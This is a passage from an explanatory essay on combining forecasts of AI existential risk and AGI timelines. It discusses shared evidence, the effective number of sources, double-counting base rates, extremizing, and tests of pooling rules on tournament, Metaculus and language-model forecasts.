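The survey also asked people for the overall probability directly, and the logarithmic pool of those answers was 23.2%. Bates took its closeness to 18.7%, the result of pooling the estimates for each step and then multiplying, as a sign that the answers were consistent. But multiplying each person's own estimates first and then pooling the products by the same rule gives 2.3%, about a tenth of the pooled direct answers.

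## Shared evidence and double-counting

Bates's 42 respondents came from online communities whose members read many of the same reports, so their answers probably contained much less information than 42 separate investigations would have. Most collections of AI risk estimates have this problem. How much harm it does depends on whether a forecaster averages the estimates or multiplies the evidence behind them.

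### Repetition in averages and in products

Averaging gives an argument extra weight if it is counted more than once. Suppose a forecaster adds a second threat model that also gives 20%, without noticing that it is the first one reworded. The logarithmic pool of 0.4%, 5%, 20% and 20% is 5.7%, up from 3.6%, and the linear pool is 11.4%, up from 8.5, even though the forecaster has no new evidence. Listing the 0.4% reference class twice instead would lower the pools to 2.1% and 6.5%. Even a hundred copies of the threat model would bring both pools close to 20% but never above it.

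Multiplying evidence has no such limit, so counting shared evidence twice can produce false confidence. Suppose two people start from a prior of 1% and each reaches 5% after investigating, a shift of 1.65 in log odds. Their combined estimate should depend on how much of their evidence is the same.

| Share of each person's evidence that both hold | Total evidence in log odds | Combined probability |
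|---|---|---|
| none | 3.30 | 21.5% |
| half | 2.48 | 10.7% |
| all | 1.65 | 5% |

In the middle row, the two people hold three pieces of evidence, each with a weight of 0.83. Both people saw one piece, and each saw one of the other two alone. Treating their estimates as independent counts the shared piece twice. This error grows quickly with more people. If ten people all moved from 1% to 5% by reading the same paper, their combined estimate should still be 5%, but multiplying their likelihood ratios gives more than 99.999%. Overlap also limits extremizing, which moves a pooled estimate further from a starting point because each source holds only part of the evidence.

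The exact correction is to count each piece of evidence once. *Combining Overlapping Information* works through examples, including yes-or-no trials such as coin tosses. If two people each watched 100 tosses of a coin, and 50 of those were tosses they both saw, they have seen 150 different tosses between them. Evidence about AI doesn't come in countable units, so forecasters need a rougher measure.

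### The effective number of sources

Suppose each of n sources gives an estimate equal to the truth plus an error. The errors average zero and have the same variance, σ², which is their average squared size. Any two sources' errors have correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The average of all n estimates then has an error with this variance:

variance = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²]/n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r]/n

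The term nσ² comes from each source's own error, and the term with r comes from the n(n − 1) ways of pairing one source with another. An average of m independent sources would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal gives the number of independent sources that would be as informative as the n correlated ones:

m = n/[1 + (n − 1)r]

| Correlation r | 3 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources | Limit, 1/r |
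|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Ten sources whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two independent sources. Adding more sources of the same kind would never bring the total to two, because the part of the error they all share doesn't average out.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived this result and called the upper limits "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, described the contribution of one more correlated expert as "usually very little". In the example with r = 0.5, an eleventh source like the others raises the effective number from 1.82 to 1.83. An equally accurate source with unrelated errors would raise it to 2.82,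 provided the forecaster gave it enough weight.

The formula assumes that the sources are equally accurate and equally correlated. If instead one source's errors are twice as large as another's and the correlation between their errors is above 0.5, the most accurate combination gives the worse source a negative weight. The formula also ignores any bias that all the sources share, so ten forecasters who are all too pessimistic by the same amount would still count as ten if the rest of their errors were unrelated. Clemen and Winkler gave special attention to errors that follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve extended to several quantities), because it is easy to work with and often a reasonable approximation. For small probabilities, that approximation is more plausible in log odds, since a 0.4% estimate can be too high by at most 0.4 percentage points.

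The limit of 1/r also applies only to someone who sees just the final estimates. A forecaster who knew which evidence was shared could separate it out, and the private evidence would keep adding up, as it did in the half-shared example.

Experts' judgments in other fields are often highly correlated. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu) describes a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual advertising pages from the same five facts. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

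These correlations are between judgments, so they can't simply replace r in Clemen and Winkler's formula, which uses correlations between errors. Good forecasters' judgments correlate partly because they are right. But Robin Hogarth had found in 1978 that if r is the correlation between judgments, the square root of the same expression is the factor by which averaging improves a typical expert's correlation with the outcome. For the 13 managers, the expression comes to 1.6, so their average's correlation with the true page counts would be about 26% higher than a typical manager's. An unlimited number of similar managers would raise that to only 29%.

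Nobody can measure r for estimates of human extinction, because there are no outcomes from which to calculate errors. The best available substitute is to trace where the estimates came from.

### Who draws on whom among AI estimates

Aird (2020) compiled a database of existential risk estimates and warned that they were unlikely to be very independent, since many of the people behind them had probably seen each other's figures or talked at length. For example, James Fodor's estimate of 0.05% for AI was a direct response to Ord's 10%, offered largely to show how far the two disagreed. People who agree with a published figure have less reason to write a reply, so replies are probably further from the original than a randomly chosen second opinion would be.

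The organizers of the 2022 tournament gave participants a list of seven earlier forecasts of AI risk. Four were 5%, and the others were 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. Six of the seven match figures in Aird's database, which suggests that the list came from the same small literature. One participant later guessed that an eighth of their group had copied Carlsmith's chain of premises and filled in their own numbers. Someone who averages the tournament's results with the forecasts on the list may count some of those forecasts twice, though none of this proves that the list changed anyone's answer.

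Carlsmith's own 5%, the 9.15% median implied by Open Philanthropy's reviewers, and the superforecasters' 1% all concern the same six premises in Carlsmith's argument. The disagreement about the probabilities is informative. But all three totals omit any route to disaster that the premises don't cover, and asking more people about those premises wouldn't fix that.

Survey respondents may also have read the threat models. Suppose the respondents in the invented survey would have said 2% but moved to 5% after reading the threat model that gives 20%. With their original 2%, the logarithmic pool is 2.7%, rather than the 3.6% from earlier sections. The 3.6% counts the threat model twice, once directly and once through the survey.

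Estimated dates for AI milestones depend on each other in the same way. According to *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, people may be treating one another's timelines as independent when nearly everything they know comes from the same ten or so people. In October 2022, 91 readers of two online forums answered a related survey about whom they defer to on timelines. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. The readers chose whether to take part, so the survey can't show how common such deference is among forecasters in general.

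A commenter on the post described such a chain. In 2018, more than a dozen people told the commenter that AI would soon reach a certain threshold, citing smart people they trusted. When the commenter questioned a couple of them further, the claim turned out to come from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. AI reached the threshold about a year later. Together, the reports provided about as much evidence as a single report, although its source happened to be well informed.

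Epoch AI's review of timelines contains similar links. Cotra's comparison with the human brain had half the weight among the review's models, and Cotra's personal forecast was also on its list of judgments. The list also included a forecast by Holden Karnofsky, who worked at the same organization as Cotra, and the other forecasters on it could read Cotra's model too. This hardly affects the average of the judgments. Counting Cotra and Karnofsky as one source, with half their combined weight, would change the 57% chance of arrival by 2050 to 58%. The dependence matters more to someone who sees five forecasts close together and concludes that the answer must be about right.

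More recent forecasts share data as well as opinions, and much of the data comes from METR's measurements of task length. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how METR's measure would respond to slower growth in computing power, and Becker works at METR. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog whose writer has joined METR, uses the measure to forecast progress in software engineering. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* cites the measure's rapid growth in 2025 and demonstrations the writer had seen among its reasons for an updated forecast. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panelists about METR's benchmark and the arrival of AGI together, so they had the measure in mind even if they gave it little weight.

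If METR's tasks make AI look more capable than it is in ordinary work, all these forecasts could be wrong in the same direction. Forecasters who share data can still disagree about what drives the trend, and that part of their reasoning is separate. For example, Whitfill and colleagues project that AI will complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation of the same data suggests.

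*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) found that 52 of the 71 substantive quantitative events in the public record behind frontier AI forecasts came from a single measurement program. Only seven AI systems had both an estimate of training compute (the computing power used to create the system) and a METR task length. None of the 35 systems with openly available weights had a METR task length. Groups that fit curves to this record are mostly using the same few data points.

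The 241 AI models that supplied the 10% estimate of existential risk mentioned earlier are probably an extreme case of shared evidence. Developers train such models on much of the same text, which presumably includes the published estimates. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.9, all 241 together would provide about as much information as 1.1 independent sources.

### RAND's claim about independent methods

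In a 2026 RAND report, Sarma and colleagues conclude that the consistency of the shift toward earlier AGI dates "across independent methods strengthens the signal", but they note that all the methods have serious limitations.

Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power draw on much of the same evidence. AI researchers, traders and modelers all saw the same systems come out. ChatGPT, for example, appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers. Sarma and colleagues note that prediction markets often move quickly after major releases.

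Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives AGI by 2040 a 20% chance. Estimates from three methods then shift, and the forecaster considers each shift three times as likely if AGI is coming by 2040 as if it isn't. If the shifts are independent, the forecaster should raise the 20% to 87%. If all three result from the same news, the forecaster should raise it only to 43%. If half of each method's evidence is common to all three, the probability should be 69%.

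The report's other examples of agreement have similar problems. It describes growth in computing power, rising benchmark scores and the increasing length of tasks AI can complete as independent trends that can corroborate one another. But more computing power helps raise the scores. Whitfill and colleagues go further, using a model in which spending on compute also drives better algorithms. They derive from it that growth in task length must be proportional to growth in compute. If they are right, those two trends provide little separate evidence about the future.

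Broomell and Budescu's mathematical model of expert agreement shows why using different evidence may not make experts' judgments independent. In the simplest case, two experts each rely, without error, on a different fact, and their judgments are exactly as correlated as those facts.

Sarma and colleagues also cite an "independent European policy assessment", which found it plausible that AGI would arrive between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. By their own description, the assessment reviewed the same evidence, and RAND published it. They are more careful elsewhere in the report, where they advise against averaging forecasts as if each were an independent data point and warn that corporate forecasts and investment can reinforce each other. They also say that there are few independent modelers and that forecasters and AI companies share social networks, which can lead to correlated errors.

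A weaker version of the claim holds up, which is that the shift toward earlier dates is probably a response to something real. Each method has its own flaws, such as sensitivity to the wording of survey questions or uncertainty about the computing power of the brain, and these unrelated flaws are unlikely to have all pushed dates earlier at about the same time. But we can't tell from the agreement whether the response was the right size, because everyone may have over- or underreacted to the same news in the same way.

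Agreement between methods is even weaker evidence when one team runs all of them. Kokotajlo and colleagues' 2026 timelines model can project when programming will be automated from METR's task lengths, from how much AI speeds up programmers, or from AI companies' revenue. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the three versions gave nearly the same date, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident. The team tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, which helps, but one person's general sense of how fast AI is moving could still affect all three. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* reports that adding experts generally improved accuracy much more than adding methods. Participants in that study estimated statistical correlations, so the result is only suggestive for AI forecasts.

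### Counting the base rate twice

A forecaster who pools estimates can count a base rate twice, once as a separate estimate and again as part of the others. Suppose the respondents in the invented survey started from the reference class's 0.4% and moved to 5% because of what they know about AI, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 13. Their 5% already includes the base rate. A forecaster who averages the log odds of 0.4% and 5% gets 1.4%, which is what the respondents would have estimated if their evidence had a likelihood ratio of only 3.6. Double-counting the base rate therefore halves the effect of their evidence on the log odds.

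If the threat modeler also started from 0.4%, the reference-class estimate adds no new information, and the pool should include only the other two estimates.

| Estimates in the pool | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4%, 5% and 20% | 8.5% | 3.6% |
| 5% and 20% | 12.5% | 10.3% |

Removing the base rate nearly triples the logarithmic pool's estimate, a larger change than switching between the two pooling rules. Keeping the base rate is reasonable if the other estimates were made without it. Kahneman and Tversky designed their correction toward the average for that situation.

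Before pooling, a forecaster should therefore find out what estimate each source started from. This is possible with a single modeler but rarely with a published survey. If the starting estimates are unknown, reporting both 3.6% and 10.3% is more honest than choosing one without saying why.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest precaution is to collect people's independent impressions, meaning what they believe from their own reasoning, before they see anyone else's answer. Suppose one person's impression is 10% and two others' are 1%, so the average is 4%. If they speak in turn, starting with the person at 10%, and each reports the average of their own impression and every report they have heard, the reports are 10%, 5.5% and 5.5%. These average 7%, and the first speaker's impression has two thirds of the weight.

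Some AI forecasters already try to keep their own impressions separate from other people's views. Aird's database marks Rohin Shah's 5% as his opinion before he updated on what others believed. In *broad timelines*, a forecaster gives probabilities close to a personal view "to avoid deference cascades", but adds that this view is hard to separate from other people's because it came from talking to many of them. A commenter on the post about deference argues that someone who hears that AI is a certain number of years away for technical reasons may believe they are weighing the reasons when they are deferring to the speaker.

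Collecting estimates before discussion could waste information, since discussion lets people share what they know. However, Hastie, Burrows and Xia (2016), in *Information-Pooling in Wisdom of Crowds Judgments*, report that most tests have found no dramatic advantage for groups that share information before judging, although idealized examples imply that sharing should help under some conditions. One possible reason is the shared information bias that Tausczik and Boons describe in *Distributed Knowledge in Crowds*, in which groups concentrate on what everyone already knows. Recording estimates both before and after discussion lets a forecaster use the later ones and still see how much of the agreement existed beforehand.

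Forecasters can also publish their sources. The post about deference suggests saying, for example, that a median of 2030 came from spending half an hour putting personal guesses into Cotra's model, or that it is simply Cotra's view. This takes almost no effort and would make estimates much easier to trace. But it depends on people knowing what influenced them, and the commenter's point about technical reasons casts doubt on that.

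Once the links are known, a forecaster can group related estimates before weighting them. Suppose the reference class and the survey still give 0.4% and 5%, but there are now three threat models, which give 15%, 20% and 25% and rely on many of the same papers.

| Treatment of the three threat models | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|
| Three separate sources | 7.3% |
| One and a half sources (a correlation of 0.5) | 4.7% |
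| One source | 3.6% |

The middle row weights the threat models by their effective number of sources. The reference class and the survey each get a weight of 1, and the threat models get a combined weight of 1.5, for a total of 3.5. This weighted average is the most accurate if the groups are independent of one another and every source is equally reliable. The correlation of 0.5 is a guess, but counting the models as three sources also assumes a correlation, of 0, and counting them as one assumes a correlation of 1.

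Forecasters also have to decide which sources belong in the same group. The analysis of the 2022 deference survey grouped Cotra, Karnofsky, Cotra's model and the AI researcher Paul Christiano together, and noted that other groupings were possible. It is better to choose the groups before seeing the estimates, because anyone who chooses them afterwards can move the result in whichever direction they like.

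Another approach is to try to measure the overlap. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, Palley and Soll asked each person for their own estimate and a guess at the average of everyone else's. Their method, called pivoting, uses the two answers to separate common from private information.

Suppose a large crowd is estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. Everyone has seen the same 20 tosses, of which 30% were heads, and each person has also seen 20 private tosses. The true rate is 70%, so the private tosses average 70% heads and people's estimates average 50%. Each person expects other people's private tosses to match their own estimate, so their guesses about the crowd's average estimate average 40%, halfway between the shared 30% and the average estimate of 50%.

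The crowd's estimates are 10 points above its guesses because the private evidence pointed upward. The simplest version of the method, minimal pivoting, adds this gap to the average estimate and gives 60%. Adding the gap twice would give the true 70%, but only someone who knew that half of each person's evidence was shared would know to do that. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes a stronger correction than minimal pivoting.

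Palley, in *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, tested pivoting in three experiments, one in a controlled setting and two with real-world forecasts. Minimal pivoting could do significantly better than the crowd's simple average. But Palley and Soll found that it tended to help most when the true rate was close to 50% and less when it was close to 0% or 100%, which is a serious limit for small risks. If a group's estimates of extinction risk averaged 5% and its guesses of others' estimates averaged 12%, minimal pivoting would give −2%. Working in log odds would avoid negative probabilities, but the experimental results might not carry over.

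The psychologist Dražen Prelec's "surprisingly popular" method uses the same kind of question to choose between answers. People answer yes or no and predict what share of others will say yes, and the method picks the answer that is more common than people predicted. If 65% of a crowd says that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania but the crowd predicts that 75% will, the method picks "no", which is correct. It works here because people who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others will get it wrong. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and the method would produce a yes or a no when the forecaster needs a probability.

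## Extremizing and the tests of pooling rules in tournaments

Nobody can yet measure how much evidence the forecasters of AI risk share, so anyone who pools their estimates has to guess. The guess matters because an average is not extreme enough when people hold separate evidence that points the same way. Extremizing corrects for this by moving the average further from a starting point. Researchers have tested extremizing and the pooling rules on hundreds of questions about elections, wars and other events whose outcomes are now known.

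### Why averages can be too timid

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, studied forecasts from a geopolitical tournament set up by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The forecasters' average probabilities were too close to 50%, and two separate effects can produce this.

Averaging probabilities can overstate a small risk, because there is far more room for error above a low probability than below it. Suppose the best possible estimate of a risk is 1%, and two forecasters misjudge its odds by a factor of ten in opposite directions. They report 0.1% and 9.2%, which average 4.6%. The median of a large group doesn't have this problem, and an average of log odds arguably doesn't either.

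The other effect is hedging. Forecasters know they are missing information, so they sensibly report less confidence than their evidence would suggest if it were complete. Suppose each member of a group has evidence pointing to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Each halves the log odds to allow for what they might be missing, and so reports odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. If they hold different pieces of evidence, the group is missing much less than any one member, but the mean, the median and the logarithmic pool are still 67%.

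Baron and colleagues correct for both effects by multiplying the log odds of the average by a factor a:

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a × ln(p/(1 − p))

Here p is the average and p′ is the extremized probability. A factor of 1 leaves p unchanged, and a factor of 2 turns the group's 67% back into 80%. More generally, if everyone has multiplied their log odds by c, the correct factor is 1/c.

They estimated the best factors from 80 yes-or-no questions in the tournament's first year. Participants rated their own expertise on each question, and the researchers split them into a more expert half and a less expert half.

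| Forecasters and type of average | Best factor | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The results fit this explanation. Medians needed less correction than means because only hedging affects them. Forecasts from self-described experts needed less than other people's, presumably because the experts thought they were missing less information. After the correction, the half who described themselves as less expert scored better.

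The size of the improvement is less certain, because the researchers chose each factor to give the best score on the same questions they used to measure the improvement. They also left out a question they considered misleading, on which the average was on the wrong side of 50%. Extremizing reduces accuracy most on such questions. Hedging also may not be the main effect in every group. Baron and colleagues report later cases in which the best factor was below 1, probably because the original forecasts were much too extreme.

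### The partial-information model

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, start with a basket containing a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, tosses it and gets heads. Anyone who sees the toss should think there is a 2/3 chance that the coin has two heads. Suppose two forecasters both report 2/3. If they saw the same toss, the right combined answer is 2/3. If they saw different tosses of the same coin, it is 4/5. The correct extremizing factor is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, but we can't tell from the two reports which case applies.

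Their partial-information model extends this to any number of forecasters. It treats everything that could be known about an event as a pool of tiny pieces, some favorable to the event and some unfavorable. The event happens if the favorable pieces outweigh the unfavorable ones. Each forecaster sees some of the pieces and correctly works out the event's probability from them, so forecasts differ only because forecasters have different information.

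In the simplest version, each of n forecasters uses a share δ of the pool, and any two of them have a fraction λ of their information in common. The best factor is then:

factor = m√(1 − δ)/√(1 − mδ), where m = n/[1 + (n − 1)λ]

The formula for m is the same as the one for the effective number of sources in the previous section, with overlap in place of correlation. The factor applies to a scale based on the normal distribution, which behaves much like log odds. The table shows the result for five forecasters who each use 10% of the available information and all report 70%.

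| Information that any two forecasters share | Factor | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6.7 | 99.98% |
| half | 1.7 | 82% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 72% |
| all | 1 | 70% |

Teams of superforecasters often need little or no extremizing because their members know a great deal and discuss it with one another, so each member's forecast already reflects most of what the team knows. The same reasoning applies to people who have spent years reading one another's work on AI risk.

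Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar also tested their model on 44 superforecasters and 123 events from the tournament's second year. They estimated the overlap for each event from its forecasts alone. The linear pool had a Brier score of 0.132, the logarithmic pool 0.128 and the new method 0.123. Giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.152. Some extremizing therefore helped even with superforecasters, though the gain was small.

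A more general result supports extremizing without assuming this model. Powell, Satopää and colleagues state in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* that any average that always stays within the range of the individual forecasts is underconfident. This applies to both the linear and the logarithmic pool, but it doesn't determine how far to extremize either.

### Moving away from the prior

The formula that Baron and colleagues used pushes every estimate away from 50% because it assumes that a forecaster with no information would say 50%. The partial-information model makes the same assumption, which its creators chose as a natural starting point. But only 23 of their 123 events happened, and someone who knows nothing about a proposed disaster shouldn't give it a 50% chance.

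Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, extremize away from the prior instead. In their example, the US economy has grown by 3% a year on average, and three models predict growth of 3.5%, 1.5% and −1% for next year. The average prediction is 1.33%, which is 1.67 percentage points below the prior of 3%. Since the models' evidence points to lower growth on balance, the combined forecast should be lower than their average. For three experts, Neyman and Roughgarden recommend multiplying the gap by 1.41, which gives a forecast of 3 − 1.41 × 1.67, or about 0.6%. The factor is 1.29 for two experts and approaches √3, or about 1.73, for large groups.

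These factors come from a worst-case guarantee. Neyman and Roughgarden measure a method's improvement on the prior as a share of the improvement available to someone who knows all the experts' evidence. With three experts, choosing one estimate at random guarantees 33% of that improvement, averaging the estimates guarantees 52%, and extremizing the average away from a known prior guarantees about 60%. No method that ignores the prior can guarantee more than 56%.

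The guarantee requires roughly that each extra piece of evidence improves the forecast less than the one before. Some evidence violates this condition because it is only useful in combination. Suppose an event happens if exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, and each expert sees a different coin. Both experts say 50%, although together they know the answer. No pooling formula can recover the answer from two reports of 50%.

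For log odds, moving away from the prior means multiplying the distance between the pool and the prior:

extremized log odds = prior log odds + a × (pooled log odds − prior log odds)

This extends Neyman and Roughgarden's result, which was for ordinary averages of numerical estimates. The table applies the formula, with a factor of 1.5, to 3.6%, the logarithmic pool of the three invented estimates.

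| Prior | Extremized estimate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 3.1% |
| 1% | 6.7% |
| 0.4% | 10.3% |

With a prior of 50%, extremizing the pooled estimate of 3.6% by a factor of 1.5 moves its log odds from −3.28 to −4.92, or 0.7%. With a prior of 1%, the prior log odds are −4.60. The pooled log odds are 1.31 higher, and multiplying that distance by 1.5 gives −2.63, or 6.7%. The choice of prior therefore changes the resulting odds tenfold and determines whether extremizing lowers or raises the estimate.

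Extremizing the probability of a rare event can mean moving it away from zero. If people started at 1% and separate evidence moved each of them up to around 4%, the combined estimate should be higher than 4%. Extremizing from 50% would instead push it below 4%, as if their evidence had lowered the risk. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) describes the same error in its strongest form. Multiplying two people's odds is the same as extremizing their logarithmic pool by a factor of 2 from 50%, which counts their common prior twice if that prior wasn't 50%.

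If the reference class's 0.4% is itself the prior, as in the last row of the table, extremizing by 1.5 gives the same answer as removing the reference class and averaging the log odds of the other two estimates. In that case, extremizing only undoes the double-counting of the base rate. A factor of 3 with a prior of 1% would give 34%, the earlier result for three sources with completely independent evidence.

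The two effects that Baron and colleagues describe can also bias the pooled estimate of a rare event in opposite directions. Random errors tend to push the linear pool too high, while hedging toward a low prior keeps it too low. Starting with the logarithmic pool largely corrects for the random errors if they are symmetrical in log odds. The forecaster still has to choose a prior and an extremizing factor, neither of which can be inferred from the estimates.

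### Tests with human forecasters

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) reports the test that people most often cite in favor of the logarithmic pool. More than 1,300 forecasters gave probabilities for 69 geopolitical events. The extremized logarithmic pool had the best Brier score, and even without extremizing, the logarithmic pool beat the mean and the median. The best extremizing factor was somewhere between 1.2 and 3.9, a range that runs from a minor adjustment to a drastic one.

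In 1978, David Seaver asked 11 groups of four people 100 general-knowledge questions and found that the linear and logarithmic pools performed about equally well. The individual probabilities were all between 5% and 95%, a range in which the two rules rarely give very different results. For estimates of 30% and 60%, for example, the linear pool is 45% and the logarithmic pool is 44.5%.

The forecasting website Metaculus provides a larger set of questions. One analysis compared several pooling rules on 847 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. Half of the questions had at least 78 forecasters. The analysis calculated each pool once with equal weights and once with more weight on recent forecasts.

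| Rule | Brier score, equal weights | Brier score, recency-weighted | Log score, recency-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Logarithmic pool, factor of 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.115 | 0.386 |

The logarithmic pool beat the linear pool under both scores, which is the main empirical reason for using it with people's final judgments. But giving recent forecasts more weight improved the Brier score by 0.013 to 0.016, about twice as much as switching from the linear to the logarithmic pool. A linear pool with good weights was more accurate than a logarithmic pool with equal weights.

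This is probably because later forecasters have seen more news. For AI risk, this suggests that replacing a forecaster's 2022 estimate with a current one could improve the combined estimate more than refining the formula would. The benefit might be smaller for a question about 2100, since a few more months of news resolve much less of the uncertainty.

The factor of 2.5 slightly improved the recency-weighted Brier score but made the log score clearly worse, because the log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Someone who chose a factor by its Brier score could therefore produce dangerously overconfident estimates of small risks.

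In the same analysis, another rule did slightly better than every rule in the table, with a recency-weighted Brier score of 0.114. It takes the geometric mean of the "yes" probabilities without rescaling them, so its answers for "yes" and "no" don't add up to 100%. Skipping the rescaling lowers the probability of "yes", which helped because Metaculus forecasters tended to overestimate how often things would happen. The rule's success therefore reflects that tendency more than it shows how to combine evidence.

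In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues used data from geopolitical tournaments to study why some pooling methods do better than others. They separated three kinds of improvement: less bias, less random noise and better use of the information spread across forecasters. Simple averaging helped almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and methods based on Bayes' theorem achieved all three. So averaging AI forecasts may cancel out individual forecasters' random errors but leave a shared bias in place.

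### Factors fitted in hindsight

Supporters and critics of extremizing disagree about whether it would have helped anyone who didn't already know the outcomes. Unless past forecasts were perfectly calibrated, some factor will improve their scores. The forecaster who ran the 847-question analysis pointed this out after someone else found that a factor of 1.5 beat the other methods on recent Metaculus questions. By Metaculus's measure, its community was 22% underconfident before 2020 and 4% underconfident afterward, so a factor fitted to the earlier period would have been too large for the later one.

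A fairer test is to fit the extremizing factor to the previous 100 questions and apply it to the next ones. When the critic did this, extremizing did slightly better, but over about 200 recent questions the difference was almost too small to see. The critic also argued that extremizing makes less sense when forecasters can see one another's predictions, as they can on Metaculus, because they then share more of their information.

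A defender of linear pooling raised the related objection that the logarithmic pool may score better on an underconfident group's forecasts simply because it is usually more extreme than the linear pool. Giving each rule its own best extremizing factor tests this. A later analysis did so with 899 Metaculus questions, and also tried Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, which depends only on the number of forecasters. All the pools in the table give more weight to recent forecasts.

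| Rule | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Linear pool, best factor (1.60) | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Logarithmic pool, best factor (1.55) | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Logarithmic pool, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, prior of 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Logarithmic pool, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, prior of 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |

The objection is largely correct. When each rule uses its best extremizing factor, most of the logarithmic pool's advantage disappears. The Brier scores differ by only 0.001, and the logarithmic pool keeps a small advantage in the log score.

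The fifth row is the best evidence that extremizing isn't only a product of hindsight. Neyman and Roughgarden's factor comes from theory, yet it did as well as the factor fitted to the outcomes. Moving forecasts away from 36% instead of 50% did even better, as expected from their argument. But 36% is the share of these questions that turned out "yes". Nobody knew that share exactly in advance, though it was fairly stable over time, so a forecaster could have made a reasonable guess.

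A wrong prior did little harm on these questions. With an extremizing factor of 1.5, using 50% instead of 36% changes the odds by a factor of about 1.3. If the right prior is 1%, using 50% changes them tenfold. The standard formula could therefore have a long record of success on Metaculus and still fail badly when used to estimate the risk of a rare catastrophe.

### Pools of forecasts by language models

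Language models can answer thousands of forecasting questions cheaply, which makes it much easier to test pooling rules. But their forecasts are so similar that pooling them may add little information to a single model's forecast.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini on 568 Metaculus questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, whereas Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. By the effective-number formula, three sources with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and three people in the cited range are equivalent to 1.9 to 2.5.

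The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two models' errors on a question always include the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any evidence. The models were also older, and the training data for some of them probably included the outcomes of certain questions. Excluding the most suspicious questions hardly changed the result, however.

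Other work also finds strong correlations. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that when the same questions are hard for every AI model, adding more AI models eventually stops reducing the error. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among five AI models, scoring all 101 permitted combinations on 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination used a specially trained model twice and Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 once each.

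Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself, but it was the hardest to replace. The best team without it scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team using the same 113 questions they scored it on, so the exact figures may not hold up on new questions. They present the ranking as more reliable than the size of the gaps.

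In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) made the largest direct comparison of pooling rules. They used ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores AI forecasts of real events, and sorted 70 AI forecasters into 16 overlapping groups whose members had answered the same questions. They tested whether a pair of weaker models could match the best model in its group. For rules with fitted weights, they fitted the weights on half the data and tested them on the other half.

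| Rule | Pairs that matched or beat the group's best model | Pairs that did at least as well as both members |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 6.2% | 66% |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 4.6% | 61% |
| Linear pool, fitted weights | 28.1% | 96% |
| Log-odds pool, fitted weights | 7.5% | 91% |

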